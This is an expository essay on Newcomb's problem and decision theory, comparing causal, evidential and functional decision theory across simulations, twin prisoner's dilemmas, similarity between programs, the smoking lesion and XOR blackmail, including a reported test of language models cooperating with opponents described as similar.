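Lewis argued for this equivalence by removing details from Newcomb's problem until only the prisoner's dilemma was left. In both problems, an agent may take or leave $1,000, and nothing she does now can affect whether she also receives $1,000,000. The problems differ only in the condition for receiving the million. A prisoner receives it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand, while in Newcomb's problem the agent receives it if and only if someone has predicted that she will leave hers.

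Lewis then weakened Newcomb's condition in steps. The prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, since a computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that pays out the million without anyone forming a belief about the agent. The payment only has to depend on some process whose outcome could have supported a prediction. Running a replica of the agent is such a process, so the condition can become that she receives the million if and only if her replica does not take his thousand. Another person in the same predicament is also a replica, though perhaps a poor one. If that person is the other prisoner, the result is the prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis described as "two Newcomb problems side by side".

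Evidential reasoning can favour leaving the thousand even when the replica is very poor. Lewis averaged the probability that the replica is right if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it is right if she leaves it. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand once this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million, so the threshold is again 0.5005. Below it the problem has the same structure, but everyone agrees that she should take the thousand.

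José Luis Bermúdez challenged the equivalence, and Céspedes (2013) defends Lewis against him in *There are replicas and replicas*. Badici (2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. For instance, someone facing Newcomb's boxes knows the predictor's record, while an ordinary prisoner may know nothing comparable about her partner. That difference disappears if both stories stipulate an exact copy of the agent.

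The other prisoner has his own money at stake, whereas the simulation in the predictor's computer gets nothing. This difference doesn't affect the calculations above, but it matters to an agent who is unsure whether she is real or simulated.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

If the program ran a faithful simulation of the agent, the simulated agent saw what looked like the same boxes and had the same thoughts. An agent looking at the boxes therefore can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, the money hasn't been placed yet, and her choice will cause the program to fill box B or leave it empty. Several writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, have suggested that this uncertainty gives even an agent who follows causal decision theory a reason to take one box.

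Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation and that she is the real agent, and suppose that in either case she cares only about how much money the real agent ends up with. Leave aside the program's occasional faults. If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of two puts $1,000,000 in box B, and the real agent will collect it whether he takes one box or both. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing therefore gains 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $500,000, and costs 0.5 × $1,000, or $500. It comes out $499,500 ahead. (With one fault in a hundred runs, the gain is $490,000.)

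Her reasoning uses only ordinary causation. Her beliefs about what the other instance will do don't affect the result either. Carlsmith calculates that for an agent who is 99% confident that both instances will take one box, taking one box is worth $995,005 and taking two is worth $495,505, which is again a difference of $499,500.

The argument requires that the agent can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Carlsmith imagines a room with "you're the sim" written on the wall. A simulated agent who cared about the real one would take one box there. The real agent, in a room with different writing, would then take both and leave with $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong. A predictor who wants to be accurate therefore has to make the two rooms look alike. The argument also requires a simulated person whom the agent could be. There might be no such person if the predictor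 reached her forecast by proving a theorem about the agent's code.

With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent assigns a probability above 1 in 1,001 to being the simulation, so the probability needn't be one half. The threshold rises as the prize in the opaque box shrinks. If that box can hold only $2,000, the probability must be above one third.

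How the program uses its simulations matters more. If it runs three and goes by the majority, the agent might be any of four instances, so she gives a probability of 3/4 to being a simulation. If she is a simulation, the other two will agree with each other because they are copies, and her act has no causal effect on them, so she can't change the majority. One-boxing therefore gains nothing in that case and costs $1,000 if she is real, for an expected loss of $250. The causal agent takes both boxes, even though she is more likely than before to be a simulation and cares just as much about the real agent's money. An FDT agent takes one box whether the program runs one simulation or three, because in her hypotheticals all the runs change together.

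### Selfish agents and selfish twins

The argument also depends on what the agent wants. Carlsmith considers an agent who wants money for herself, whichever instance she turns out to be, and who knows that the predictor will shut the simulation down once it chooses. If she is the simulation, she gets nothing either way. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. The table shows how taking one box instead of two changes what she cares about when the program runs a single simulation.

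| | She wants money for the real agent | She wants money for whichever instance she is |
|---|---|---|
| **She is the simulation** | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She is the real agent** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| **Expected change at even odds** | +$499,500 | −$500 |

Carlsmith treats the claim that the simulation *ought* to care about the real agent as a complaint about the agent's goals, which decision theories normally take as given. He accepts that causal agents with the right kind of concern for each other will take one box in cases that involve simulations. But under CDT, agents without that concern should still take two.

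Each player in the twin dilemma is selfish by stipulation. A twin may not know whether she is in the left room or the right one, but she knows that defecting adds $1,000 to her own money in either room. Her uncertainty therefore doesn't change the causal calculation, and Carlsmith concludes that uncertainty about who one is can't rescue CDT.

Carlsmith adds that the uncertainty isn't essential to such cases. The authorities could give one copy a blue hat and the other a red hat, so that each knows which it is. He thinks the copies should still cooperate if their choices are still correlated closely enough and the benefits of cooperating are large enough. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might be accurate without running any simulation, and he doubts that the case for one-boxing should depend on how the predictor works.

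His last reason is that the thought of being a simulation isn't what convinces him to take one box. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem repeatedly with Monopoly money. He tries lunging for the second box at the last moment, or choosing by the number of letters in a sentence he has just made up. The opaque box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both. When the real money arrives, he expects to feel that one box means a million and two boxes mean a thousand, and this feeling doesn't involve any doubt about whether he is in a simulation.

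A causal theorist would have predicted all the results of the practice rounds, vivid as they are. She would add that each time Carlsmith took only one box, he left $1,000 in play money behind. Carlsmith admits that he has no deep answer to this objection. He also notes that the example works best when the predictor has a very detailed model of him, since a rougher one would fail to track his tricks.

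### The 2026 essay and its critics

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who leans towards CDT, objects to the simulation argument on different grounds in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay's two main complaints are that FDT doesn't explain how other functions would differ if the agent's own function gave an output it doesn't give, and that the theory's supposed advice is often absurd, especially when the agent can already see what the predictor did. Bentham's Bulldog reports that many functional theorists defend such advice by saying that the agent, for all she knows, might be the simulation.

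The essay gives two objections to that defence. First, we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't it. Second, decision theory generally assumes a self-interested agent, so if she were the algorithm, she would care about the algorithm, not someone in the outside world. The second objection is Carlsmith's point about selfishness, applied to defenders of FDT instead of defenders of CDT.

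Readers who replied to the essay disputed both. One wrote that if the agent can tell that she is conscious and the simulation is not, the two differ in a way that influences her decisions, and the simulation no longer predicts them well. He also said that he isn't selfish in the required sense, because if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside to be happy too. In his view, every decision theory becomes somewhat incoherent when combined with that kind of selfishness. Another reader gave the example of a selfish causal agent who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent hopes that the chooser will pick the two scoops, but as the chooser he will pick the one.

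The reply about consciousness is strong against an agent who uses her consciousness as a reason for taking two boxes. A faithful simulation of her would include the step "I am conscious, so I am the real one", even though that conclusion would be false in the simulation. It would then choose two boxes, so the real agent would find box B empty. But the reply doesn't prove that she is wrong about herself. If she has experiences and the simulation doesn't, she may know which one she is, even though the simulation produces the same words.

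In the ice cream example, what a selfish causal agent wants before the copying conflicts with what he does after it. Some causal theorists accept such conflicts as rational, as they do with the twins.

FDT doesn't need the defence that the essay attacks, at least in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The functional calculation doesn't depend on the possibility that the agent is the simulation. Even if she were certain that she was real, she would reach the same figures, as long as yesterday's run used the same function and the same input. But if she sees something that proves she is real, and the simulation saw something else, the program evaluated her function on a different input. The two outputs might still agree, but the stipulation no longer guarantees it.

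The essay's objection about undefined differences between functions is also weakest here, because with an exact simulation there is only one function to consider. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no answer in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, and doubts that a realistic predictor would.

### Spohn's case for one-boxing within CDT

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal theorists should take one box even if they are certain they are not the simulation. He had defended two-boxing since the 1970s, along with the usual explanation that two-boxers end up with less money because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find that explanation self-pitying.

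He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she actually drinks. By noon the scan will be over and she will have no reason to drink. If she can foresee this tonight, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink.

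Spohn solves the problem by separating the decision from the act. Graphs in decision theory usually have a node for the act but none for the state of mind that produces it. He adds a node for the agent's beliefs and desires as they form an intention, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. If the agent makes up her mind before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then the better option by ordinary causal reasoning, since $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon.

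Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The prediction and the act are correlated, and neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. Ellery Eells had assumed that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. In that case, an agent who is aware of her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act and should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the common cause is the decision itself, so that by deciding to take one box, the agent causes the predictor to expect it. This causation runs forward in time. If we leave the decision out of the causal graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the prediction, but it only reflects their common cause.

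Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, even though the agent may not hear about the boxes until she is standing in front of them. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along because she is rational, and that deliberating uncovers this commitment. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

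Most causal theorists accept that an agent who can bind herself before the prediction should do so. They disagree with Spohn about an agent who hasn't bound herself. If she can still reconsider in front of the boxes, reconsidering would earn her another $1,000 by CDT's own calculation. If she can't, she no longer has a choice to make, and the case doesn't show what she should choose.

Spohn's graph closely resembles FDT's, with arrows from one top node to both the act and the prediction. But his top node is a state of mind at a particular time, while FDT's is the output of a function. The difference matters if engineers write the agent's code, let the predictor's program run it, and only then install it in the machine that will face the boxes. The agent had no state of mind before the prediction, so unless the code itself counts as her commitment, Spohn's argument gives her no reason to take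 one box. FDT still recommends taking one box, because the predictor's program evaluated the same function on the same input. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to a causal graph, which is closer to how FDT draws the problem.

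## Programs that resemble the agent without being copies

An exact copy of an agent makes the same choice as she does unless something breaks, but most programs she might meet resemble her less closely. One might be an earlier version of her code, or a system of different design that has usually made the same choices as she has. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the degree of resemblance makes no difference to what she should do, because her act doesn't affect the other program in any of these cases. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it can determine what she should do, so an agent who follows FDT needs to know how much resemblance is enough.

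### The threshold for cooperating

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the twins' payoffs, so that she gets $1,000 if she defects, plus $1,000,000 if the other program cooperates. Let c be the probability that the other program cooperates in the hypothetical where the agent cooperates, and let d be the probability that it cooperates in the hypothetical where she defects. Her expected payoffs are:

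Cooperate: c × $1,000,000

Defect: d × $1,001,000 + (1 − d) × $1,000 = d × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better when c − d is greater than 0.001, the ratio of the $1,000 to the $1,000,000. This can be true even when the other program will probably defect whatever she does. If c is 0.4 and d is 0.3, for example, cooperating has an expected value of $400,000 and defecting has one of $301,000.

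A causal agent treats c and d as equal, so she defects. For a functional agent facing an exact twin, c is 1 and d is 0. Programs that only resemble her fall between these two cases, and c − d measures how much she controls them under FDT.

### Two things "similar" can mean

Calling two programs "80% similar" doesn't determine c and d. It might mean that the programs make the same choice with probability q = 0.8, whatever the agent does. Then c is q and d is 1 − q, so c − d is 2q − 1, and cooperating is better when q is above 0.5005. This is the same threshold as in the version of Newcomb's problem where a random fault sometimes reverses the predictor's result.

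Alternatively, it might mean that the other program runs the agent's own function with probability r = 0.8 and otherwise acts independently of her. For example, a network might connect her to a copy of herself in 80% of games and to a stranger in the rest. If the stranger cooperates with probability s, then c is r + (1 − r)s and d is (1 − r)s. The difference c − d is r, so cooperating is better when r is above 0.001, whatever the value of s.

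| What "80% similar" means | c | d | c − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programs match with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The other runs her function with probability 0.8 and otherwise defects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The other runs her function with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a fair coin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two meanings of the percentage differ more when it is lower. A program that matches the agent's choice half the time does no better than a coin flip, so she should defect against it. But if the other program has a 50% chance of running her function and otherwise defects, cooperating earns her $500,000 on average, while defecting earns her $1,000.

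Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a solution concept for games based on an idea close to the network example. They start from a strategy that all players follow and ask whether any player would gain by switching. The test for a Nash equilibrium assumes that the others keep their strategy when one player switches. In their test, each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. With the twins' payoffs, mutual cooperation passes their test when b is at least 0.001, which matches the threshold for r. Their concept reduces to Nash equilibrium when b is 0 and requires the shared strategy that is best for all players when b is 1. Kundu and colleagues treat a player's switch as evidence about what similar players will do, so the idea is closer to evidential decision theory (EDT) than to FDT.

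### Why a record of matches is not enough

An agent who knows how the other program works can calculate c and d. If she knows only how often the two have agreed in the past, she can badly misestimate them. Suppose two unrelated programs each cooperate in a random 1% of games and defect in the rest. Both defect in 98.01% of games and both cooperate in 0.01%, so their choices match 98.02% of the time.

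The programs match this often only because both nearly always defect. Because neither program depends on the other, c and d are both 0.01, so cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. An agent who mistook this match rate for q would value cooperating at $980,200 and defecting at $20,800.

She would learn more by comparing the other program's cooperation rate in games where she cooperated with its rate in games where she defected. In this example both rates are 1%. But she would cooperate in only about 100 of 10,000 games, and an agent who has never cooperated has nothing to compare. Because the threshold is low, she would also have to tell a difference of 0.002 from no difference, which would take roughly a million games between programs like these. Even if she found a difference, it would only be a correlation, and a functional agent disregards correlations that don't come from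 her decision function.

Past agreement may also be a poor guide to how a program will play the current game. Suppose someone copies the agent's code and adds one line at the top that makes the program defect in every prisoner's dilemma. The new program shares almost all of her code and agrees with her on every other problem, but her function has no influence on its output in this game. A program with entirely different code could agree with her in every prisoner's dilemma because it bases its choice on the same considerations.

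FDT still lacks a measure of similarity between algorithms, which it would need to quantify resemblance. *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves the problem aside because the dependencies in its examples are clear. But in its version of the twin dilemma, the other player runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm", and the agent still reasons as if the two outputs were certain to match. That assumption needs an argument when the other program is only an approximation.

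A functional agent who is unsure whether the other program depends on her function can average over the possibilities. If she gives probability w to its computing exactly her function and 1 − w to its being independent, c − d equals w. With the twins' payoffs, she should then cooperate whenever w exceeds 0.001, unless she also gives weight to the possibility that the program tends to do the opposite of what she does. FDT thus recommends cooperating with almost anything that might be like her, even though nobody knows how to estimate that probability to within one part in a thousand. A defender could answer that small probabilities matter whenever the stakes are this lopsided, as they do for someone buying insurance. With less extreme payoffs, less depends on tiny probabilities, but the agent needs much stronger evidence of similarity before she cooperates.

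### Topper's evolutionary model

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses less extreme payoffs. Each player gets 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Defecting adds 3 to the agent's payoff and the other player's cooperation adds 6, so c − d must exceed 0.5 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. This requires a match rate above 0.75, or a probability above 0.5 that the other player runs the agent's function.

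Topper considers two agents whose decisions are "80% correlated", and takes this to mean that if one cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.8. If the other also matches defection with probability 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 for cooperating and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for defecting. A functional agent therefore cooperates, but she would defect if the probability of matching were 0.7. She also defects against a causal agent, because her graph has no connection between her function and that agent's act.

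Topper simulated a population of 10,000 agents, with three types in equal numbers, to see which would prosper. Defectors, which stand in for causal agents, always defect, and cooperators always cooperate. FDT agents receive a signal of the opponent's type, which is right with probability 0.9, and use it to calculate how likely the opponent is to be another FDT agent. They assume that any FDT agent who receives the same signal will make the same choice.

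When the signal indicates another FDT agent, it is right with probability 0.9, and the opponent has read its own signal correctly with probability 0.9. The chance that the opponent is running the same function on the same input is therefore 0.81. This is above 0.5, so the FDT agent cooperates. On either of the other signals it defects. In the first generation, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
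|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **Defector** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types because they sometimes misread the signal and cooperate. They more than make up for this loss when they meet each other.

In each generation, Topper paired the agents at random 100 times. He then copied 1% of them, weighted towards high scorers, removed 1%, weighted towards low scorers, and reassigned 0.1% to a type chosen at random. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and a signal accuracy of about 0.65 was enough for this to happen eventually. At 0.6 or less, they never found cooperation worthwhile, so they behaved exactly like Defectors and spread at the same rate. Topper also reports that FDT agents did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

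Topper concludes that functional agents can invade a population of causal agents, but not the reverse. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When he started with about nine causal agents for every functional one, the functional agents still won in the end, but without the random reassignments the ratio stayed near nine to one. Reassigning agents to random types pushes any lopsided population towards equal numbers, whichever type earns more. Topper reports that functional agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were about equal, so the reassignments, not higher earnings, seem to have brought their numbers up to that point.

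The simulation also builds in the similarity that an agent would have to discover in practice, because Topper programmed any two FDT agents with the same signal to act alike. He admits the odd result that even when only FDT agents remain, those who receive a Defector signal still defect, although they should be certain that their opponent is like themselves. A program with a fixed rule to cooperate only when it received an FDT signal would have earned as much as an FDT agent in the first generation, without reasoning about functions.

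Topper's other test with similar agents is a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. Over many generations the population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents.

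We can learn little about CDT from this result, because Topper had his causal agents ignore one another when they estimated the average. A causal agent doesn't believe that her guess influences other causal agents' guesses, but she can still predict them. If she expects the other agents to reason as she does, she can reach the same answer as a functional agent. Topper concedes that his treatment of causal agents is "perhaps rather shallow".

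### Ten voters

Similarity matters in a different way when success requires many agents to act together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They argue that if all ten know that they all follow CDT, none of them will vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. If all ten instead follow functional decision theory, she sees that the others' decisions depend on the same function as hers. If that function returns "vote", all ten vote and she gains $999,000, and if it returns "stay home", she gets nothing, so she votes for her own gain rather than out of altruism.

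Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting (here, staying home) is not always better by causal standards. A causal agent should vote whenever she thinks the chance that the other nine all vote is above 0.001. If she treats their choices as independent, a 47% chance of each voting is enough (0.47⁹ ≈ 0.0011), so she doesn't need to be convinced that the others will vote. Ten causal agents will all vote if they start out moderately hopeful about one another, and all stay home if they start out pessimistic. FDT's advantage here is that a functional agent doesn't need to start with a favourable opinion of the others.

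That advantage shrinks quickly if the others only resemble her. Suppose that each of the nine runs her function with probability r, independently of the rest, and otherwise stays home. At r = 0.9, all nine run her function with probability 0.39, and voting is worth about $386,000. At r = 0.4, that probability falls to about 0.00026, and she should stay home and keep her $1,000. In the twins' game, she should cooperate at any r above 0.001. The same threshold applies to voting if the nine are not independent and a single fact about the group determines whether all of them run her function or none do.

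Topper extends the same reasoning to real elections. He argues that a voter who stays home should imagine that people who think like her stay home too, which is disastrous if she wants her views to prevail. Applying this argument requires an estimate of how many voters decide by a process like hers, because people can share her opinions without sharing her way of deciding whether to vote.

### Programs that observe their own similarity

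In the cases so far, the agent has to work out for herself how similar the other program is. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens if both programs are told how similar they are. Two people each submit a program, called a policy, to play a game on their behalf. Before acting, each policy observes a single number, possibly with some random noise, that represents how differently the two policies make this decision.

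One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a policy with a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

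If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate, and neither can gain by changing her threshold alone. Suppose one lowers hers to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy defects 20% of the time, which raises her payoff by 0.2. But her opponent's policy also responds to the larger gap and defects 10% of the time, which lowers her payoff by 0.3. With these payoffs, the change hurts her if her opponent's cooperation falls by more than a third as much as her own, and here it falls by half as much.

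Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the noise is evenly distributed and mutual cooperation pays at least 2, in every equilibrium of this example either both policies always defect or both players submit the same positive threshold, no higher than the maximum noise. They also prove more generally that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player more than her opponent could hold her down to. Programs that read each other's full code can reach the same range of outcomes. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. More natural measures of difference, such as those on which a policy is never closer to another policy than to its own copy, help to rule out the lopsided outcomes.

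None of this requires FDT. A player's choice of threshold affects the number that the other policy receives, so a causal agent choosing which policy to submit could choose one that cooperates, like the programmer who writes the code for both twins. A causal agent who chose whether to cooperate after seeing the number would still defect.

The learning experiments suggest that such policies don't arise easily. When the researchers started with random policies and trained each in turn to do as well as possible against the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. The researchers then added a preliminary stage that trained each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against randomly generated policies. After that, training the policies against each other led to partial cooperation.

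Kundu and colleagues ran a related test on nine language models, telling each how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, and never at higher scores. The models also interpreted the score differently, though many treated it as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. When their reasoning covered an opponent that didn't match, most assumed it would defect whatever they did, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. Each setting had only ten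 samples per model, and the similarity scores in the prompt were not based on the models' actual behaviour. In a later experiment, the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores, so their cooperation is not evidence that they can detect when another program mirrors them.

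## Correlations that do not come from a shared computation

An agent's choice can be correlated with an event even though nothing that produces the event computes her decision function or anything like it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should hold the event fixed when she compares her options, just as she would under causal decision theory (CDT). Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares give an example in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In their version of Newcomb's problem, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and she knows that the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If her function returned "one box", her eyes would still be blue and box B would still be empty, so she would leave with nothing instead of $1,000.

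An evidential agent would do the same, because she already knows her eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The theories recommend different choices if the agent has never seen her own eyes. Suppose half of all people have brown eyes, and 99% of those take only one box. Taking one box is then good evidence of brown eyes. An evidential agent values one box at $990,000 and two boxes at $11,000, the same figures as when the predictor simulates her. A functional agent thinks box B has a 0.5 chance of being full whatever her function returns, so she values one box at $500,000 and two boxes at $501,000.

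This predictor is right about 99% of people, so a good record doesn't establish that a forecast depends on the agent's function. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Levinstein and Soares hold that a reliable predictor's decision depends on the agent's algorithm whatever method he uses, even if he only looks up her whereabouts in an appointment book. The two passages are consistent only if a "reliable" predictor is one whose forecast would have matched whatever her function returned. An appointment book could meet that condition if whoever compiled it had studied how she decides, but not if they had relied on her eye colour.

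### The smoking lesion

The best-known problem of this kind is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, some people have an arterial lesion that causes a love of smoking and, in 99% of cases, lung cancer. People without the lesion get lung cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

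If people with the lesion smoke and people without it don't, the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The lesion corresponds to a disposition to take both boxes, and cancer to an empty box B. An evidential agent therefore values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains, even though refraining doesn't protect her. A causal agent smokes. Gibbard and Harper, who pointed out the parallel, argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

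A functional agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. A causal agent can use the same graph for both problems with the labels changed, but a functional agent can't. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of how she decides, so her graph has an arrow from the output of her function to the prediction. An arterial lesion contains no such model, so in her graph for the lesion problem, the arrow from her function leads to her act but not to cancer, and smoking has the higher expected utility.

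Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument that starts from CDT. If a causal agent can make a binding promise to take one box before the predictor makes a forecast, she will, because the promise will cause the predictor to fill the box. She will refuse to make a binding promise not to smoke, even before any cancer develops, because it won't cause her to stay healthy. So the two problems differ by her own standards. She can still reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has left.

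The graph's details are awkward because the lesion changes what the agent wants. She might be running either of two functions, one under which she values smoking and one under which she slightly dislikes it, and she doesn't know which. If p is her probability of having the lesion, smoking is better by only p × $1,000, because the first function determines what she does only if she has the lesion.

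Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory (EDT) relies on the oddity of applying decision theory to an agent who is unsure of her own desires. An agent who notices a craving for cigarettes already has the bad news, so smoking gives her no further evidence and EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the defence and add that in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to worry about. They call the smoking problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it.

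### The termites and the letter

XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, is meant to show that EDT goes wrong even for an agent who knows herself perfectly. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and considers sending her a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house is infested and she will refuse. The letter explains this rule.

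Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, her house must be clean and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must be infested and she loses $1,000,000. An evidential agent therefore pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because the correlation holds however well she knows her own desires.

Now suppose that 1,000 households are in this position and that 100 of them have termites.

| | Letters sent | Money collected | Infested houses |
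|---|---|---|---|
| **Every household would pay** | 900 | $900,000 | 100 |
| **Every household would refuse** | 100 | $0 | 100 |

Whether a letter arrives depends on what the household would do, but the number of infested houses doesn't. A functional agent draws an arrow from her function to the letter and none from her function to the termites. Her expected loss is $100,900 if her function returns "pay" and $100,000 if it returns "refuse", so she refuses. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 even when her house is infested and no letter comes. This makes the difference $1,000 instead of $900 but doesn't change the advice.)

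A causal agent also refuses, but she imagines a different result of paying. If she has the letter and termites, she thinks that paying would have left her with both and $1,000 less. In that hypothetical, an infallible predictor has made a mistake. A functional agent thinks that if her function had returned "pay", the letter wouldn't have come and the termites would still be there. She therefore controls whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. EDT cannot separate the two, because once the agent has the letter, both paying and refusing are evidence about the termites.

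An evidential theorist can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Functional theorists use a similar argument from wealth in the twin dilemma. But among the recipients, only the payers have clean houses. Refusing keeps the letter away from people with clean houses, and across all households, a policy of paying costs an average of $900. The argument from wealth therefore favors paying if we compare only households with letters, but refusing if we compare all households.

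EDT can also go wrong without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who may take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. If she follows EDT and expects to take the $1, she treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit her, so she values it at −$900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her expectation. Causal and functional agents take the $100, because in their hypotheticals that choice doesn't make a ray strike any more likely.

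### Traits of the agent

Termites are clearly not part of how an agent decides, but it is less clear whether some of her own traits are. In Psychopath Button, a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

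A causal agent treats whether she is a psychopath as a fact that her act can't change. If a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to her and her own death −99, pressing looks good as long as she thinks her chance of being a psychopath is below 1%. But the more inclined she becomes to press, the higher she thinks that chance is. On the account of deliberation that James Joyce defends, she ends up nearly certain that she won't press, but still gives pressing a small probability.

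Levinstein and Soares's functional agent reasons more directly that if she pressed the button, she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press it. Their graph has an arrow from her function to her psychopathy. They justify the arrow by saying that psychopaths simply are people who act, or would act, in certain ways in certain circumstances, and that her function determines how she would act. They accept that she was born either a psychopath or not, and that pressing the button can't cause her to have been born differently.

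They treat a similar problem in the opposite way. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss, which makes the despot crueller. Of those without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

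If she ignores the evidence her choice gives about whether she has the lesion, the chance that she has it is 20% and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an evidential agent values shooting at about −16.7 and does not shoot. A causal agent who leans towards shooting takes this as a sign of the lesion, and her deliberation settles when she thinks she has a 25% chance of having it, which makes both options worth 0. Levinstein and Soares say that she then shoots with probability 25%, however strong the correlation. With Joyce's figures, the probability is about 32%. It approaches 25% as the correlation becomes perfect, and she then averages −7.5, whereas never shooting would give her 0.

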